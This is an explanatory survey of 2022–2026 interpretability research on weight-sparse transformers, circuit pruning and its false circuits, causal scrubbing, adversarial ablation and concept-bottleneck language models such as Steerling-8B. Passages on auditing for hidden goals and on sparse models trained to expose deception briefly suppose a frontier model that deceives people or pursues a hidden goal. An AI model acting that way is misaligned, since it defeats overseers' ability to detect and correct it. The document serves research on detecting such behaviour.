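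The team also traced how a model tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. When the code defines the variable, one attention head copies the name `current` onto the token for its value, either `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it.

Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team chose them because they looked simple. Even so, the two harder ones have many more connections to the rest of the network:

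| Behaviour | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without task examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | Unlikely |

The right-hand column gives the team's own judgement. This column may matter more for alignment than the number of edges in the finished circuit, because an auditor looking for a hidden goal would have no task examples to start from.

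### Bridges to dense models

To apply sparse circuits to dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention block and each feed-forward block. Each bridge's encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's by multiplying them by a matrix and keeping only the largest results. Its decoder, another matrix, converts the sparse model's activations back.

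Three terms join the sparse model's usual next-token loss:

- **Translation error.** This is the normalised squared difference between the encoder's output and the sparse model's actual activations, plus the same for the decoder in the other direction.
- **Dense to sparse.** Run the dense model up to some block, encode its activations, and let the sparse model finish. The loss is the difference between the resulting prediction and the dense model's own.
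- **Sparse to dense.** Run the sparse model first, decode its activations, and let the dense model finish. The loss is again the difference from the dense model's own prediction.

Apart from the weighting of the terms, the total is

L = L(next token) + Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)] + Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ))) + Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

Here dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse activations before block i, fᵢ and gᵢ are the encoder and decoder, and Dᵢ and Sᵢ are the remaining blocks of each model. The dense model's prediction is y, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The last two terms matter because a translation can have a small squared error but still lose the details that determine the output. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ ways to mix the two models, but the training covers only the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

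The team tested bridges by using them to steer a four-layer dense model. In the first experiment, they chose a sparse-model channel that showed which kind of quotation mark had opened a string. They measured how this channel differed between single-quoted and double-quoted strings, translated the difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations while that model read a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

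The second experiment used a different sparse model, bridged to the same dense one. In Python, `while True` needs a colon after it, while `return True` needs a new line. One of the sparse model's channels was strongly negative throughout lines that began with `if`, `while` or `except`, which all need a colon at the end. The team gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and steered it towards the channel's value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the first experiment.

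These results cover only two simple behaviours in one small model, and the researchers picked the channels by hand. The experiments show that directions from the sparse model can change the dense model's output as expected, but the dense model might still reach its answers by different steps. A bridge also brings back the translation problem that sparse models were supposed to avoid. The team points out that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose directions are the sparse model's channels. Any conclusion about the dense model therefore depends on how accurate the bridge is.

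There is also some indirect evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. Tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict tend to be hard for a dense one, and the correlation is about as strong as it is between two dense models trained from different random starting points.

### Model organisms and narrow sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues propose two uses that do not involve building a sparse frontier model.

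The first is a series of interpretable "model organisms" with abilities up to the level of GPT-3. Biologists study fruit flies partly because much of what they learn applies to other animals. Similarly, researchers could catalogue the circuit patterns in a readable model and then look for them in frontier models. This approach assumes that transformers learn the same patterns regardless of size or sparsity, which the team considers plausible. In their forum post, Gao and colleagues say they expect the work to have an impact mainly through a fully interpretable model of moderate size, because such a model could contribute to a general theory of cognition.

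The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment on the post how the method would scale to larger circuits, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper acknowledges that complex behaviour in a capable model would produce extremely large circuits, which people might need AI systems to interpret, and that some behaviour may have no simple description. A GPT-3-level model organism would help to settle that question, but the largest models in the width and sparsity comparison had about 15 million nonzero weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

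The second proposal is for developers to train a sparse model, with bridges to the frontier model, on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This would take much less compute than imitating the whole model, but somebody would have to choose the training examples. If the frontier model deceives people in ways that the examples do not include, nothing in the training would lead the sparse model to learn the circuits responsible.

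OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests that researchers could either extract sparse circuits from existing dense models or find more efficient ways to train models to be interpretable. Other groups made progress on both in 2026.

### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million weights on short logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They set between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero, so even the sparsest model had roughly 40 million nonzero weights. These models have more nonzero weights than those in the OpenAI team's comparison, but they are much less sparse and do a much narrower task. In one experiment, Sheng and Fu compared the circuits for proofs that combine several rules with those for the individual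 rules. Ablating the parts found only in the combined circuits made a sparse model worse at combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on single rules. This suggests that circuit extraction can separate the parts of a model that carry out the steps of a simple kind of reasoning from the parts that combine those steps.

Getting readable neurons takes less compute when activations are limited instead of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block to be active at a time. A language model described what activated each neuron and used the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. They also estimated that making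 a model about 2.3 times wider would let it use 8 active neurons instead of 64 without loss of performance. But each neuron still connects to every residual channel, so reading the weights is no easier than in a dense model.

The same model served as a test for post-hoc tools, since the directions its neurons write to are known. A sparse autoencoder recovered these directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, a similar tool that predicts a block's output from its input, reached 0.71. Both had the right number of directions and level of sparsity, which researchers would not know for an ordinary model.

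Mixture-of-experts models, which many developers already use for efficiency, are sparse in another way. A router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The weights inside the experts are nearly all nonzero, but the model uses only some of them for any one token. The OpenAI team suggested combining this design with weight sparsity. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, tried a different change, in which each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one channel. A language model described what activated each channel, and they scored how specific the descriptions were:

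| Model | Prediction loss | Specificity of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| One channel per expert | 2.417 | 0.523 |

A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model scored 0.489, so the built-in channels were about as readable as the post-hoc features. The new design had a slightly lower loss than the dense model with about the same compute per token, though it stores more than twice as many weights. It performs a good deal worse than a standard mixture of experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that whole experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models can be specific enough to label in plain language, although some superposition probably remains. This is compatible with the low score in the table, because an expert can have a clear function even if it shares its output channels with others.

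The most direct answer to the cost problem is to make an existing dense model sparse after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few, and researchers can ablate it like a neuron. The team factored all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 and needed less than 1% as much training text as a model with the same number of nonzero weights that the team trained from scratch with the OpenAI method, which had a loss of 3.45.

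On two of four tasks, the circuits in the two models were about equally compact. On the other two, ablating the circuits reduced the converted model's performance but barely affected the model trained from scratch. However, only about 68% of the weights in these models were zero, and the team turned off activation sparsity in the model it trained from scratch, so this did not test the OpenAI method at its best. Yan and colleagues also applied their method to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices. Errors accumulate as more matrices are replaced, and in GPT-2 Small the loss was 3.90 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by changing the weights, so the fine-tuned model may no longer compute its answers in the same way as the original.

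## Testing whether a readable circuit is the real computation

A small, readable circuit can still misdescribe how a model works. The model may do some of its computation in parts that researchers have not examined, or the extraction method may assemble a mechanism that the full model never uses. Researchers have found both problems in transformers designed to be readable.

### Softmax linear units

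An early attempt to make language-model neurons readable by design changed only the activation function, the simple nonlinear function in each feed-forward neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of values for all the neurons in a block. Softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1, in the same way as attention does with its scores. Each neuron then multiplies its value by its share.

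Neurons with large values therefore suppress the rest. For example, the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that strongly activates one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

The neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after the new function removed this loss in performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters. To measure interpretability, the researchers looked at text that strongly activated each of 600 neurons, without knowing which model a neuron came from. A neuron passed if they could find, within a minute or two, one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models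 with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

The normalisation that restored performance may also have allowed features to stay hidden. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their spread, so multiplying the list by a positive constant does not change the result. Suppose a feature is spread over two of four neurons, as in (1, 1, 0, 0). The new function shrinks it to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalisation turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result as if the feature had been ten times stronger. Later layers can therefore use the feature at full strength, while a researcher examining the neurons before normalisation sees only faint activity.

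To check for this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits with performance recovering once the model could pack features together again. Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who looked only at the readable activations could wrongly believe they understood every feature. They later lost confidence in their interpretability test because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does when it is weakly active.

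### How pruning can produce false circuits

In weight-sparse transformers, the doubt is about the method that extracts the circuits. Pruning switches off as many nodes as it can while keeping the loss on one task low, but that objective doesn't require the remaining nodes to work as they did in the full model. Drori reproduced most of the OpenAI team's results on circuit size as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, but also found several kinds of mismatch between the pruned circuits and the two-layer models they came from.

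In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after text such as "when rita went to the woods,". Drori replaced the right answers with absurd ones, "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The full model has no reason to contain a mechanism for this nonsense task, yet pruning found a circuit that did it with over 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, while the real task needed about 10.

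Pruning cannot change any weights, but choosing which nodes to keep is a form of training. A model with 10,000 nodes contains more than 10⁸⁷ sets of 30 nodes, and the algorithm can search for one that happens to give the desired answers. Earlier researchers used similar methods to get good performance on vision tasks from networks with random weights.

In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit skips this step because it has no query or key nodes, so its head gives every token equal weight. It still works because its only remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words, so an average over the whole text mostly reflects the name. Anyone who read this circuit would conclude that the model does not need to locate the name, when doing so is a crucial part of its computation.

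A node's activation depends on everything that feeds into it, so pruning upstream nodes can change what it represents. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. This could happen if the node normally receives +1 on every name and −1 on female names, and pruning removes the first input. That node still separates the genders after pruning. Another node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

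A related effect occurs in dense models when developers prune them to save computing power. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons but left in place all 26 attention heads in a well-studied circuit for picking the right name in a sentence. The heads that normally promote the right name then suppressed it, and accuracy fell to 17.7%.

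In another of Drori's tasks, the model reads text such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and must choose "him" or "her" to match the first of the two names. The names had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed with the wrong rule, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender instead of matching the first's.

The full model was right 89% of the time on prompts like these and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun on same-gender prompts, which means they used only the second rule. Others did much better on those prompts.

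Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would rule out this error, but researchers usually do not know which prompts are missing. It is therefore important to test a circuit's predictions on new kinds of input, as the OpenAI team did with long lists and unmatched brackets.

Layer normalisation can also make a small circuit look more powerful than it is by amplifying the few nodes that remain after pruning. Suppose the residual stream has a size of 10 just before the final normalisation, and 20 nodes together contribute 2 in the direction of the right answer. Normalisation divides that contribution by the stream's size, giving 0.2. If pruning keeps only two of those nodes, their contribution before normalisation is 0.2. But if pruning also shrinks the stream to a size of 1, the result is still 0.2, so the two nodes appear to have the same effect as 20. Drori confirmed that the stream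 is smaller in pruned models.

### What the replication puts in doubt

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that these results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. They also do not show that the OpenAI team's own circuits are wrong, since Drori's models were smaller and trained on English stories instead of code. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. In hindsight, Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

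The replication weakens the main evidence that sparse models are easier to interpret, since that evidence is the size of their pruned circuits. The OpenAI team pruned sparse and dense models the same way, but the method could still have favored one kind. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a pruning method that produces faithful circuits.

Claims that two models share a circuit are also fragile. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights set to zero, both trained on the same logic proofs. The ten most important attention heads in each model overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

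### Stricter tests

The simplest remedy deals only with layer normalisation. For each batch of text, researchers run the full model, record the numbers its normalisation layers divide by, and reuse them in the pruned model. In the example above, the two remaining nodes would then count for 0.02 instead of 0.2. When Drori froze the normalisation this way, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller one, so freezing does not solve the whole problem.

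#### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a complete explanation of a behaviour. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If the explanation is correct, certain activations are interchangeable, so the test swaps them and measures whether the network still performs well.

For example, suppose a network reads three numbers, and the explanation is that part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs whether either check succeeded. A should give the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping its activations between the two runs should make no difference. The explanation gives no role to part C, so C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as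 many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run.

The parts of the model that supposedly don't matter receive activations from random inputs instead of zeros or averages. This keeps their activity within its normal range while removing any information about the current input. The test should expose many of Drori's circuits that use the wrong rule, because the nodes left out of such a circuit include those that carry the first name's gender. With random activations, these nodes would often push the full model towards the wrong pronoun.

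The test can be hard to pass. Redwood applied it to the standard explanation of the two attention heads that continue repeated text, and the explanation recovered only 35% of a small model's performance. Adding details, such as matching up to three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%. For a model that checks whether parentheses balance, the most detailed explanation recovered 72%.

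Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish features that always occur together in the test data. If every prompt contains one male and one female name, a node that detects whether the first name in the prompt is female would pass equally well under the label "the second name is male". It is also hard to know what score is good enough. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that Redwood stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor scores. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model, and recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict.

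#### Random and adversarial ablation

Deleting everything outside a circuit can miss important parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score for "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the score by 5. A stricter test sets each part outside the circuit to any strength from zero to full. The strengths can be chosen at random or, in adversarial ablation, by an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination.

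Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, show how much this matters. They split the weights of a small dense model into about 10,000 simple parts and looked for the ones that make it predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They extracted one circuit by ordinary pruning, and another that also had to withstand random and adversarial ablation:

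| Method | Parts in circuit | Probability of "her" with other parts deleted | With other parts at random strengths | With other parts at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pruning | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Pruning with random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks excellent in the first two tests and is easy to read. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". Both pathways are also prominent in the larger circuit, so the small one is not made up. But it omits the parts that limit other predictions. It also gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign in any circuit. Braun and colleagues think much of the published research on finding circuits probably has this problem.

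The more faithful circuit had 150 parts rather than six, which made it far harder to understand, and even it did not fully withstand the adversary. Researchers must also decide how strong the adversary should be. When Braun and colleagues tested their whole set of parts, the model's predictions held up fairly well after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation but collapsed after 160. They do not consider complete robustness necessary. A commenter on Drori's post also recommends adversarial ablation, but warns that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter suggests making the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of text, so that it cannot tailor them to individual inputs.

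### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid false circuits is not to prune. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete a single weight, leave the rest of the model intact and look for changes across ordinary text. They don't have to choose a task first, and there is no pruning algorithm that could create a new mechanism by deleting thousands of nodes. They then give a language model the places in the text that account for 90% of the total change in predictions, with eight tokens of context on either side. The language model writes up to 100 Python functions for each weight, and the researchers keep the one with the best score.

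The score comes from restoring the weight only in certain places. Let L₀ be the normal model's loss, Δ the increase in loss from deleting the weight everywhere, and L(f) the loss when the weight is present only where function f is true. Then

recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L₀)/Δ

The inverse is recovery measured with the weight present only where f is false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where f is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where f is false leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75.

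A function that is always true would have perfect recovery and explain nothing, so the researchers reject any function that is true at more than half of all tokens. A function that picks tokens at random scores roughly the fraction it picks, so under this rule it can score at most about 0.5. One weight in the OpenAI team's model passed easily with a function that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

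A function might still fit only the text it was written for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each one on new text, first on a single sample and then on ten more. In the strictest test, a weight passed only if its average score over the ten samples was high enough and clearly better than chance:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
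|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's pass rate is about twice the dense model's on one new sample and more than six times as high in the strictest test. Much of the dense models' apparent interpretability was therefore due to chance. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

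The gap between sparse and dense models is more meaningful than the exact percentages. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models by pass rate stayed the same. The rates cover only feed-forward weights. Weights with larger effects were easier to explain, and about a quarter of these larger-effect weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

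The kinds of function allowed matter too. One weight in the string-closing circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. When the functions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

Explanations of single weights can also correct a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six responded to speech verbs, but three suppressed the neuron on words such as "thought" and "believed", and seven responded to punctuation. Some of these explanations fell below the pass mark, but together they suggest that the neuron has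 several separate functions despite its simple label.

Deleting one weight at a time still has the usual weakness of ablation, since other weights may compensate for the missing one. All the new samples also came from the same kind of text as the original, so a function could pass every test and still fail on unusual inputs, much as Drori's circuits did on same-gender prompts.

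## Language models that route predictions through named concepts

Researchers label the neurons in a weight-sparse model after training it. With a concept bottleneck, they choose the concepts first and then train one unit to respond to each.

### Concept bottlenecks

The idea dates from at least 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and identify animals, but ordinary networks soon overtook those models in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with modern networks. One of their models grades arthritis from knee x-rays. A large network g turns the x-ray x into ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A small network f then predicts the severity from those ten numbers alone:

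predicted severity = f(g(x))

Training requires the true severity y and the true concepts c for every x-ray, and minimises

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises errors in the predicted severity, the second penalises errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. Koh and colleagues also tried training the two networks separately, so that f learned from the true concepts instead of g's estimates.

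Trained on both losses together, the x-ray model had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on the severity scale). A second model identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. It got 19.9% of the photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and separate training raised its error rate to 24.0%. But it identified the attributes more accurately than linear probes applied to the standard network after it was trained, getting 3.1% wrong compared with 9.3%.

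People can also correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change the bone spur value, and the predicted severity changes with it. In simulations, correcting the model's mistaken concepts raised its accuracy well above the standard network's. This depends on f receiving only the concepts. If f also received the x-ray, it might detect the "spur" there, and correcting the concept would have less effect.

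### Leakage

Language models need information beyond the named concepts, because no list of concepts is long enough to predict text. Knowing that a sentence is about West African geography doesn't determine whether the next word is "the", "a" or "Ouagadougou". Designers therefore add a side channel of unlabelled units, like the one in the earlier loan example.

This makes it easier for the labels to mislead. Leakage occurs when information passes through a part of the model whose label does not mention it. The unlabelled channel may carry a labelled concept, so the model may still use the fact that a text is about sport after someone sets the "sport" unit to zero. A labelled unit may also carry unrelated information. For example, a "bone spur" unit might output 0.91 for younger patients and 0.97 for older ones. Both values mean "almost certainly a spur", but f could learn to infer the patient's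 age from the difference. Training f on the true concept labels prevents this, because they do not contain these differences.

### An adversary for the unlabelled channel

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents concept bottlenecks for classifying text and for generating it. The classifiers have no unlabelled channel. ChatGPT proposed 208 to 476 concepts for each dataset, and a smaller model scored how well each concept matched each text. The classifiers' accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuned models' accuracy on all four datasets.

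Part of that accuracy came from a correction to the concept scores. ChatGPT had proposed concepts separately for each class, such as positive and negative reviews, and the correction set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it also made the concept labels depend on the class the model was meant to predict. A review that praised the lobster but complained about the price would count as negative, so training would push the unit for "amazing flavors" towards zero even though the reviewer had liked the flavours.

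Users can delete a concept from these classifiers. When Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced", the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 restaurant and shop reviews. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about high prices. For the rest, either that model missed the complaint or the unit for "overpriced" was responding to something else.

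For writing text, they added a small set of concept units and a parallel set of unlabelled units to Llama 3 8B. To stop the unlabelled units from carrying the concepts, they trained a linear classifier to guess the concept from those units alone. Meanwhile, they trained the units to make the classifier's guess as uninformative as possible, by minimising

Σ p log p

where the p's are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the different concepts. This sum is lowest when they are all equal. Once training ends, the classifier is no longer needed.

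To test the result, they switched on one concept unit, set the others to zero and let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. Another classifier then checked whether the text matched the chosen concept. In the table, chance is the score that the model would get if the units had no effect:

| Text | Concepts | Chance | Success without the adversary | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
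| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

With or without the adversary, the concept units identified the right concept in a text at least 94% of the time. A unit can therefore identify its concept accurately while having little control over what the model writes. Likewise, a probe of an ordinary network can accurately detect a concept from activations that have little effect on the output.

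The adversary can miss some leakage because it is linear. Suppose a text is about sport when exactly one of two unlabelled units is active, and about business when both or neither are. Neither unit is informative on its own, so a linear classifier would give each topic a probability of 50%. The output layer could still use the pair if the first unit raised the score of "goal" and lowered that of "racket", and the second did the opposite. If both or neither were active, these effects would cancel and "market" could have the highest score.

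### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, has the same kind of hybrid bottleneck but thousands of times as many concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they made one with an automated pipeline called Atlas:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about a paragraph long. A language model tags each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases, which gives about 14 million distinct tags.
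2. Group similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. Discard the incoherent clusters, have a language model name the others, and merge near-duplicates.
3. Train a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to any chunk, and run it over the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 of them are topics, and 38% of all labels fall under science. Another 80 or so describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only 8 relate to alignment. Steerling-8B can therefore show in detail what a passage is about, but it has very few labels for its own behavior.

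The labels are also noisy. A language model rated how strongly each assigned concept was present in chunks that the labelling model had not seen. The average rating was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present".

### From concepts to an output score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked words. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 masks, fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it is most confident about, and then moves on to the next block. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept such as "Mediterranean cuisine" usually spans several words. The design also gives the model a learned way to represent a missing word, which helps measure how much each word of a prompt matters.

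The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer. It splits that layer's output h into three parts:

h = k + u + r, with k = Σ aᵢKᵢ and u = Σ bⱼUⱼ

Each named concept has a learned direction Kᵢ and an activation aᵢ between 0 and 1. The model learns roughly 100,000 further concepts without labels, each with a direction Uⱼ and an activation bⱼ. The residual r is whatever remains. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at once.

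The output layer is linear, so the score for any token y is also a sum of three parts:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

In a demonstration by Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, the model continues a tenant's complaint about an unreturned deposit, and the user suppresses a concept called "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". Here is how that could work with invented numbers, if the text so far ends in "You should talk to your" and only three words are possible:

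| Part | "lawyer" | "bank" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant–landlord law (activation 0.8) | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 |
| Personal finance (activation 0.5) | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | **5.5** | **3.5** | **1.5** |
| **Probability** | **87%** | **12%** | **2%** |

Setting the first activation to zero removes the first row. The scores become 1.5, 2.7 and 2.3, and the probabilities become 15%, 51% and 34%. "Bank" is now the most likely prediction, and a reader can calculate this from the table without running the model.

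"Friend" also became more likely, because the legal concept had been lowering its score. In the real model, this side effect can raise the scores of unrelated words. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept about academic publishing, the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. Their suppression method therefore removes a concept's positive contributions and keeps the negative ones. In the example, "friend" would stay at 1.5 and the probabilities would be 19%, 62% and 19%.

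The example can also show the effect of leakage. Suppose the unnamed concepts also represented tenancy law, so that they contributed 3.6 to "lawyer" and the named legal concept contributed only 1.0. The score would still be 5.5, but suppressing the named concept would lower it only to 4.5, leaving "lawyer" with a probability of 78%.

The sum is exact because the residual makes up any difference. It would also be exact for an ordinary language model and a random dictionary, so exactness is no evidence that the concepts matter. Steerling-8B differs because its training encourages the model to use the concepts.

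### How training fills the concept layer

Steerling-8B's main training minimises four losses together:

L = L(text) + λ₁L(concepts) + λ₂L(reconstruction) + λ₃L(independence)

The first is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, and the second compares the named concepts with the Atlas labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which word. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept is active at least once,

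1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

where the a's are its activations at the chunk's hidden words. Two words with activations of 0.5 give 0.75.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the correct named concepts leave out, which shrinks the residual. Training also sets some of the residual's values to zero at random, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so the model cannot rely too heavily on it. The independence loss penalizes overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but it measures only linear dependence, so it would miss the sport-and-business code, as would the adversary of Sun and colleagues.

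To limit leakage through the named concepts, the model at first predicts words from the Atlas labels instead of its own estimates of the concepts. Its use of the labels falls from 100% of the time to 50% during the main training run, and to zero in a shorter final stage. In the last third of the main run, the named and unnamed parts began to overlap much more. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing reliance on its own estimates and to a schedule that by then hid most of the words.

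### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs ran the following tests on its own models. To see whether the cost of a concept layer grows with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right transformers and diffusion transformers, each with and without the layer. The amount of compute varied over three orders of magnitude. For each budget C, they found the model size with the lowest loss, and then fitted a curve of the form

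lowest loss = A × C^α

Adding the concept layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. For the left-to-right models, ten times more compute therefore reduces the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it.

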